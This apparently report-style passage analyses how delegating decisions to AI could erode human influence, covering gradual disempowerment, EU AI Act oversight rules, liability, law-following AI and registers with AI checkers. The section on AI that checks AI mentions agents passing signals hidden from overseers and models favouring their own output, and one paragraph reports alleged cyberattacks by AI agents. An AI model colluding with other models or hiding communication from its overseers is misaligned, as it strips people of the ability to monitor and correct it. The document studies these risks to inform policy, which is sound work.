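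*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied a kind of trading that has been too fast for people for years. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the same index of US shares. When the price of one moves, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one until the other price catches up. A typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven by 2011. The average profit from each opportunity hardly changed, so firms spent heavily on speed mainly to avoid losing trades to one another.

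No firm had to break a rule to take part, but a firm that wanted a person to approve each trade could not compete. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine makes a similar argument about the speed of future wars.

One remedy is a rule that slows all competitors together. In 2016 the SEC approved a stock exchange, IEX, that delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which makes a small speed advantage less useful there. But traders can take their orders to other exchanges, and no regulator can impose a delay on rival armies.

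### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes like these could eventually make people lose their influence over whole economies and states. Governments have served citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and companies have needed them as workers. If AI did most of this work, people could keep their legal rights but lose much of the bargaining power that made institutions respect those rights.

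If a minister wants to cut disability benefits harshly and the agency has 2,000 officers, she has to take into account that some will object, leak documents or resign. If software handles the claims under the same statute, she needs the cooperation of only a few engineers and one authorised official.

On this account, when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others. Companies that earn more by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to refuse them. Competition puts any company or country that holds back at a disadvantage. None of this requires a hidden aim or a sudden takeover by AI. Kulveit and colleagues regard rules that mandate human oversight as stopgaps because they do not remove the pressure to delegate.

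They compare this future to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxpayers. The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to weaken it. Rich democracies also spend heavily on retired people, whose labour they no longer need, partly because retired people vote. Those votes may have less influence, though, if a government can stay in power without the cooperation of officials and soldiers.

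*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and argues that the loss becomes irreversible. In its account, institutions treat human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more, so people lose the ability to contest decisions and then can't take power back. The paper offers no measurements, and irreversibility is the weakest step in its argument, since people can relearn skills and governments can cancel contracts. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

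When influence shifts to AI in the four ways described here, the law still classifies each decision as lawful. The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI grows through lawful investment until it becomes a kind of power that the law can classify as neither legal nor illegal. That seems too strong, since Judge McMahon readily treated ChatGPT's classifications of grants as the government's own.

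### Licences, signatures and slow adoption

Many laws also make it harder to delegate to AI. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, points out that around a fifth of US jobs require formal certification, and that many other rules reserve a role for a person. He focuses mainly on how such rules will limit AI's effect on the economy. The rules vary widely in how well they protect human influence.

| What the law requires | Rinehart's example | Does it preserve influence? |
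|---|---|---|
| A licensed person does the work | Surveying in North Carolina | It keeps out software acting alone, but a surveyor may still rely on software |
| A person is present | Two crew members on US freight trains | Only if they have something to decide |
| A person decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis | Partly, since AI may have summarised the evidence |
| A person controls the machine | Pilot and copilot | Largely, if they keep up their skills |
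| A person is responsible | Corporate officers certify filings | It gives them a reason to check |

Such rules can last a long time because licence holders lobby to keep them. They also bind all competitors within a country equally, which reduces the pressure to delegate to AI for speed. A federal court upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators whose maps counted as surveying, though the case concerned an unlicensed person, not an AI system. Legislatures are adding more such rules. Rinehart reports that seven states passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.

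The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as reoffending, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for using older methods is safety. A tool for detecting sepsis, for example, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

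They also reject the idea that people lose control when they stop approving each decision. Factory workers no longer make most goods by hand, but they set up, monitor and stop the machines that make them. A benefits agency might similarly specify what counts as hardship, audit the results and make every stopped payment easy to reverse. A minister could then have more influence over outcomes than when 2,000 officers each applied the rules differently. This is the strongest reply to the worry about falling reversal rates, because people may be making the important choices earlier.

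Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Uber had a poor one and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can push companies to cut corners, but note that regulation has dealt with this before, in industries from meatpacking to aviation.

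The UK survey of financial firms fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since few firms had given agents broad autonomy. But they exclude military AI, where competition may be hardest to regulate. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they also admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking their approach depends on. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control will be enough even if the systems' own aims are wrong.

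### What would settle the disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that if a person must approve every AI decision, usually either that person will approve them without real scrutiny or their organization will lose out to a less safe competitor. The two sides disagree about whether institutions that delegate too much will suffer for it and correct themselves.

Whether markets and regulators correct a shift of influence to AI probably depends on who bears the losses. A car crash is visible and hurts the company that built the car. A bank that wrongly refuses a shop owner a loan loses a little profit and never finds out. Ten funds that share a model may each do well until they all sell at once. Markets and regulators are good at correcting harm that they can see and trace to someone, but a gradual loss of human influence may produce no such harm for years.

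The agency could plant errors in the files to see whether officers still catch them, or switch the system off for a week to see whether they can do the work without it. If they can, the fall in the reversal rate from 8% to 0.5% probably means that the system improved. If they miss the planted errors and the agency cannot function without the system, Kulveit and colleagues have the better explanation. A low reversal rate would not settle the question by itself, nor would a growing share of AI in the economy, because both sides expect that growth.

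It also matters whether institutions take back authority from a system that is working as intended. Australia's Senate voted to let assessors override the home-care algorithm. That vote supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although a vote alone does not change practice. The other side would gain support if governments repeatedly dropped requirements for human judgement because their rivals had none. The Pentagon's overdue revision of its autonomous weapons directive will be an early test.

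## Proposed legal repairs and their costs

Legislators and scholars have proposed several legal repairs that governments could adopt without waiting to see whether institutions correct themselves. Some would restore an assumption about the people who make decisions, while others would replace one with something else.

### Making oversight real

The EU's AI Act tries to ensure that people understand a system and can intervene in time. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46 (Kowalczewska, 2024, *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*). Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or entitlement to public benefits, so in the EU it would cover the systems that affected the shop owner and the disability claimant.

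The human oversight rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
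- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

Someone has to define a safe state for each system in advance. A trading program may be safe once it has cancelled its orders, but a system that can end people's benefits is safe only if payments continue while it is off.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches half of the false matches and they work independently, together they catch three-quarters. Police and border guards are among the most likely users, but EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider the second check disproportionate.

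Article 14 was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July through a regulation described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. National Law Review reports that the earlier date applies to credit assessment.

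Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the July regulation also clarified their grace period. In general, an older system has to comply only after a significant change to its design, but Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems used by public authorities. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit model after 2027, and a benefits agency could keep using an old system for more than two years after that.

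The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the air force's targeting software. The official reasons, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, are that national security is the sole responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. If border guards borrowed the same software to look for smugglers' boats, the Act would apply. The legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that national security and public security are hard to distinguish in practice. Copying Article 14 into military law would also be awkward because the article is mostly about how providers design systems, whereas Kowalczewska notes that the debate on autonomous weapons puts more weight on oversight by commanders.

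The main difficulty with Article 14 is that nobody has settled what effective oversight is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no clear standard for when overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause it. A bank could teach every loan officer about automation bias and still give them two minutes per file. The trial of doctors in Pakistan suggested that training may not be enough even with more time.

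Kowalczewska replies that Article 14 is a solid start that more specific rules and good practice can improve. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published guidance on applying it, the *Human Oversight Guideline*. Regulators could use the delay to set a measurable standard, such as the share of planted errors that overseers must catch. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors Ben Green's alternative, in which an institution has to justify a system and get democratic approval before using it. That would suit a benefits agency better than a bank, because a bank has no electorate to give that approval.

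### Reserving some decisions for people

A legislature can go further and forbid machines to make certain decisions. This restores the assumptions that an authorised person decides and that a person weighs competing values. Albert and Brown (2024) would ban certain high-risk machine judgements and regulate the rest according to risk, with human oversight as the machine's "conscience". Their paper, *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, concerns systems that have crossed that threshold (*iudex* is Latin for judge), meaning they make judgements their creators did not program.

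The threshold would be a poor legal test, because Robodebt's program did what its designers told it to do and never crossed it, whereas nearly every modern system that learns from data arguably has. A legislature would do better to specify which questions software may answer. Software could decide whether the disability claimant earned too much, since payslips show his earnings. The law could require an officer to decide whether stopping his payment would cause undue hardship, because no document can settle that question. Germany's ban on fully automating discretionary decisions works in a similar way.

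Another approach is to reserve for humans only the decisions that go against someone. Under a California law passed in 2024, a health insurer can use software to help review claims, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may decide that treatment is not medically necessary. A benefits agency could likewise let software grant payments but not stop them. This would protect claimants, but the agency would pay more people who do not qualify.

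Reserving a decision for humans leads to more errors when software is more accurate. Suppose officers deciding whether claimants earn too much to qualify are wrong in 4% of cases, and software is wrong in 1%. A law that reserved 10,000 of these decisions a year for officers would cause 300 extra errors a year.

Lawmakers have sometimes had good reason to give machines more authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, mention the rules that followed a collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, which killed 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of an automatic system's instruction to climb. International rules now give the automatic instruction priority. Blycha and colleagues also argue that a duty of care can oblige people to use a tool once it outperforms them at a reasonable cost. An officer could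 then be legally required to make a decision herself, yet breach her duty of care if she ignored the software.

Supporters of reserved decisions can answer that these reduce accuracy mainly on factual questions, which the law can leave to software. It is hard to say what "more accurate" would mean when judging hardship or whether civilian deaths are excessive. Reserved decisions would still be less consistent, because different officers may treat the same facts differently.

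A legislature could require a human commander to judge whether an attack is proportionate, with an exemption for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. It would also need to give the commander enough time and information to consider options the software didn't list.

### Liability without proof of fault

A legislature could make someone pay for harm without looking for a person to blame. The law would no longer assume that a person made a choice worth judging, but it would still assume that someone answers for the result, at least in money.

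The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim seems likely. Blycha and colleagues note that a court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to deny responsibility for behaviour that its system learned later.

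The Directive would help almost nobody in the cases described so far. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The shop owner and the bank that lost €3 million to the trading program therefore have no claim under it. It also applies only to defective products, meaning those less safe than people are entitled to expect. A system that works as intended and errs once in 1,000 cases may not be defective. The Directive mainly makes manufacturers liable, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue the organisations that use AI.

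California has made a narrower change. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, so the claimant must still prove an ordinary legal wrong, and the defendant can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

A lawsuit will also soon test existing law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

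Companies are unsure of their legal position. Anthropic warned investors before its planned share offering that existing doctrines "were developed in the context of human decision-making", and that it might face claims even when a customer had supervised the agent. Blycha and colleagues also report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, and quote a former Morgan Stanley executive who said there are no agreed standards on who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

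The usual objection to no-fault liability, that it would make useful systems too expensive to run, seems weak for small, frequent errors. Suppose an agent makes a million payments a year and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account, at an average loss of €500. The losses total €50,000 a year, or five cents per payment, which an insurer could easily price. The objection is much stronger for rare disasters, such as the one at Knight Capital or a bad update to a model that many banks share. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may avoid agents altogether if they cannot insure against such losses.

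One reply is that the losses exist whoever pays for them. Without a no-fault rule, they fall on customers, who cannot test the system or limit its use. A cap on liability or compulsory insurance could deal with the largest losses. Kolt has pointed out that if liability depends on control, an operator might escape it by not controlling its agent. He would divide liability according to who could best have prevented the harm and who has the money to repair it.

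A rule that covered financial loss would suit finance, and it could also help in public administration. A benefits agency could pay a claimant's late-rent charges without proof that an officer had been careless, but the payment would not give the claimant a hearing or a reason for the decision. The rule would work poorly in war, because foreign victims face the immunity rules that protect states. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult in the US. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a US manufacturer has usually escaped liability for military equipment if the government approved its precise design and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about.

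### Building legal rules into the system

One alternative to punishing someone after a breach is to design AI systems that do not break the law. In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", agents that refuse to act illegally even when their owners tell them to. Kolt and colleagues survey the wider field, which they call legal alignment, and describe three ways to do this.

The most direct proposal is to have a system follow the rules that would bind a person doing the same work, whether or not those rules apply to software. The fund's trading program would then have to avoid creating an artificial closing price, even though a program cannot commit an offence. Developers could also teach systems the methods lawyers use in unclear cases, such as comparing earlier cases or asking what a rule is for. And they could use legal relationships as models, for instance by adopting an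 agent's duty of loyalty to the person it represents.

Kolt and colleagues favour law as a source of rules because, in a democracy, it comes from public institutions, whereas companies write most of the policies that AI systems now follow. They regard law as a minimum, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal. Recent California and New York laws on advanced AI provide some support for the idea, as they refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime such as theft or extortion if a person did it. But Kolt and colleagues find little institutional support beyond this, and no regulator seems to require a bank, agency or army to use a system built this way.

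Developers would have to decide which law applies. If a bank in Dublin rents an agent that runs on servers in Virginia and uses it to refuse a customer in Munich, the agent could follow the law of any of the three places. Someone would also have to set the highest chance of illegality the agent may accept. If that limit is 30%, about 300 of every 1,000 actions taken at the limit will be illegal. If it is 1%, the agent will refuse a request that is 95% likely to be lawful.

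Vague standards make this choice much harder. A developer can easily program a ban on orders above €50,000, but the law also requires "reasonable" steps and forbids "excessive" civilian deaths. If the developer turns such a standard into a number, the system will follow the number and may fail to serve the rule's purpose. Blycha and colleagues cite Kolt's example of an agent that runs an online shop profitably by dubious means. A price limit and a list of approved customers would not stop it from misleading those customers. Albert and Brown argue that nobody can program every rule a machine might need, and that people use judgement about whether and how far to follow rules.

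Language models weaken part of this objection, because developers no longer have to program each rule separately. Given a statute and past cases, a model can assess whether a sales message is probably misleading. But its assessment may be opaque, and it could apply the same reading of "reasonable" to millions of decisions before any court considers that reading. An official's mistaken reading usually affects far fewer people. A developer can, however, apply a court's correction everywhere at once.

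A system that refuses illegal orders could partly replace officials who might once have objected. If software had refused to issue Robodebt's notices, the minister would have had to confront the government lawyers' doubts. But a private company's reading of the law should not overrule an elected government. A better design might have the system stop, record its legal objection and let a named official overrule it. This would work in an agency or a bank, where a short delay is usually tolerable. In war, the system could refuse to attack a marked hospital, but there is no agreed rule for weighing three civilian deaths against destroying a command post.

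### Registers, records and AI that checks AI

Blycha and colleagues propose a more elaborate arrangement in which each agent has a legal identity record and a written limit on its authority. They call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An organisation enters the agent in an independent register, which links it to a legally responsible person or company.
2. A responsible person approves a digital document that sets out what the agent may do, in ordinary language and in rules that software can apply.
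3. Before each significant action, separate software compares the action with the document and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. If it lacks information, it asks a central system.
4. The software records the result. If the responsible person withdraws the agent's authority, any further agents it has created lose theirs too.

An agent cannot give another agent more authority than it has. The shop owner's bank could let its agent request documents, require approval before it waives a fee and forbid it to refuse a loan. Blycha and colleagues call this judgement "written in advance", and compare it to setting the price at which a broker should sell shares. Setting these limits in advance restores the assumption that an authorised person decides, though she decides about a class of actions and may never see the individual case. The log would record what the agent did and who allowed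 it, and so complement Caputo's dossier on how a system performs in general.

For the most serious actions, the document could require approval from two people. Blycha and colleagues cite a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's before mobilising fifty or more armoured soldiers, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. They suggest that certain attacks could require approval from both a commander and a legal officer, and that hardware inside a weapon could enforce its limits when communications fail. A second approval might not have helped at Minab, though, because both officers could have relied on the same outdated label.

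Versions of registration already exist or are under discussion. The AI Act requires providers to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, though registration does not control what a system does afterwards. Estonia is testing identity codes for agents. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, proposes tiers of registration, with the highest requiring the organisation to put up money against possible harm. Blycha and colleagues have started testing their own design in computer simulations but have not yet published results. They also invite governments to confidential commercial talks about building it, so their claims need independent testing.

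Blycha and colleagues accept that a register does not control unregistered agents, but argue that banks and other organisations could refuse to deal with them. That would hinder a fraudster's agent that needs a bank account, but not one that only needs to break into a computer, and an enemy will not register its drones.

The system may also refer too many actions to people. Suppose a bank's agents take 50,000 significant actions a day and the software refers 2% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 referrals at three minutes each would take 50 hours a day, or about seven full-time staff. Blycha and colleagues would cap the number of referrals and reduce the agents' authority when they exceed the cap. They also expect another AI system to learn from the staff's past decisions and handle more of the routine referrals.

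At that point one AI system is checking another, and the checker may be opaque too. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which models scored their own output more favourably than other models' output, and in which agents passed each other signals hidden from an overseer. A second checker also helps less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If two checkers each miss 10% of illegal actions and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If the second misses 60% of the actions the first missed, 6% get past both.

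The proposal would let the learning checker restrict an agent but never expand its authority. The checker could block an action, reduce what the agent may do or ask for a person's approval, but the fixed rules would apply whatever it recommended. Nobody would have to understand the checker fully, because its mistakes could not authorise anything the rules forbid. The checker would also run on a different model from the agent.

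A checker that can block actions works well when doing nothing is safe. Wrongly blocking a trade usually costs the fund a little profit, but wrongly blocking a disability payment leaves someone without rent money, and wrongly blocking a ship's defensive gun may get the crew killed. Blycha and colleagues recognise that a wrongful restriction can put a company in breach of contract, and would limit what the checker can do. Someone then has to decide which mistakes are worse, and a public agency or military commander cannot leave that choice to the checker.

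### Which repair suits which field

The table shows where each repair would most support each assumption. The "Finance" entry under liability applies only if the liability rule covers financial loss, which the EU Directive does not.

| Assumption | Real oversight | Reserved decisions | No-fault liability | Built-in legal rules | Registers and AI checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised person decides | | Administration, military | | | All three, but in advance |
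| People understand the tool before use | Finance, administration | | | | |
| Someone can give reasons | Finance, administration, in part | Administration | | | Finance and administration, for what happened but not why |
| A person weighs competing values | | Administration, military | | | Administration and military, but in advance |
| Someone can intervene in time | Finance, administration | Administration, military | | Finance, for clear rules | Finance, administration |
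| Someone answers for the result | | Administration, military | Finance, administration | | All three, by naming a responsible person or body |
| Where the repair does not transfer | Military use, which the AI Act excludes | High-speed trading and missile defence | Military command | Judgements about proportionality | Unregistered and enemy systems |
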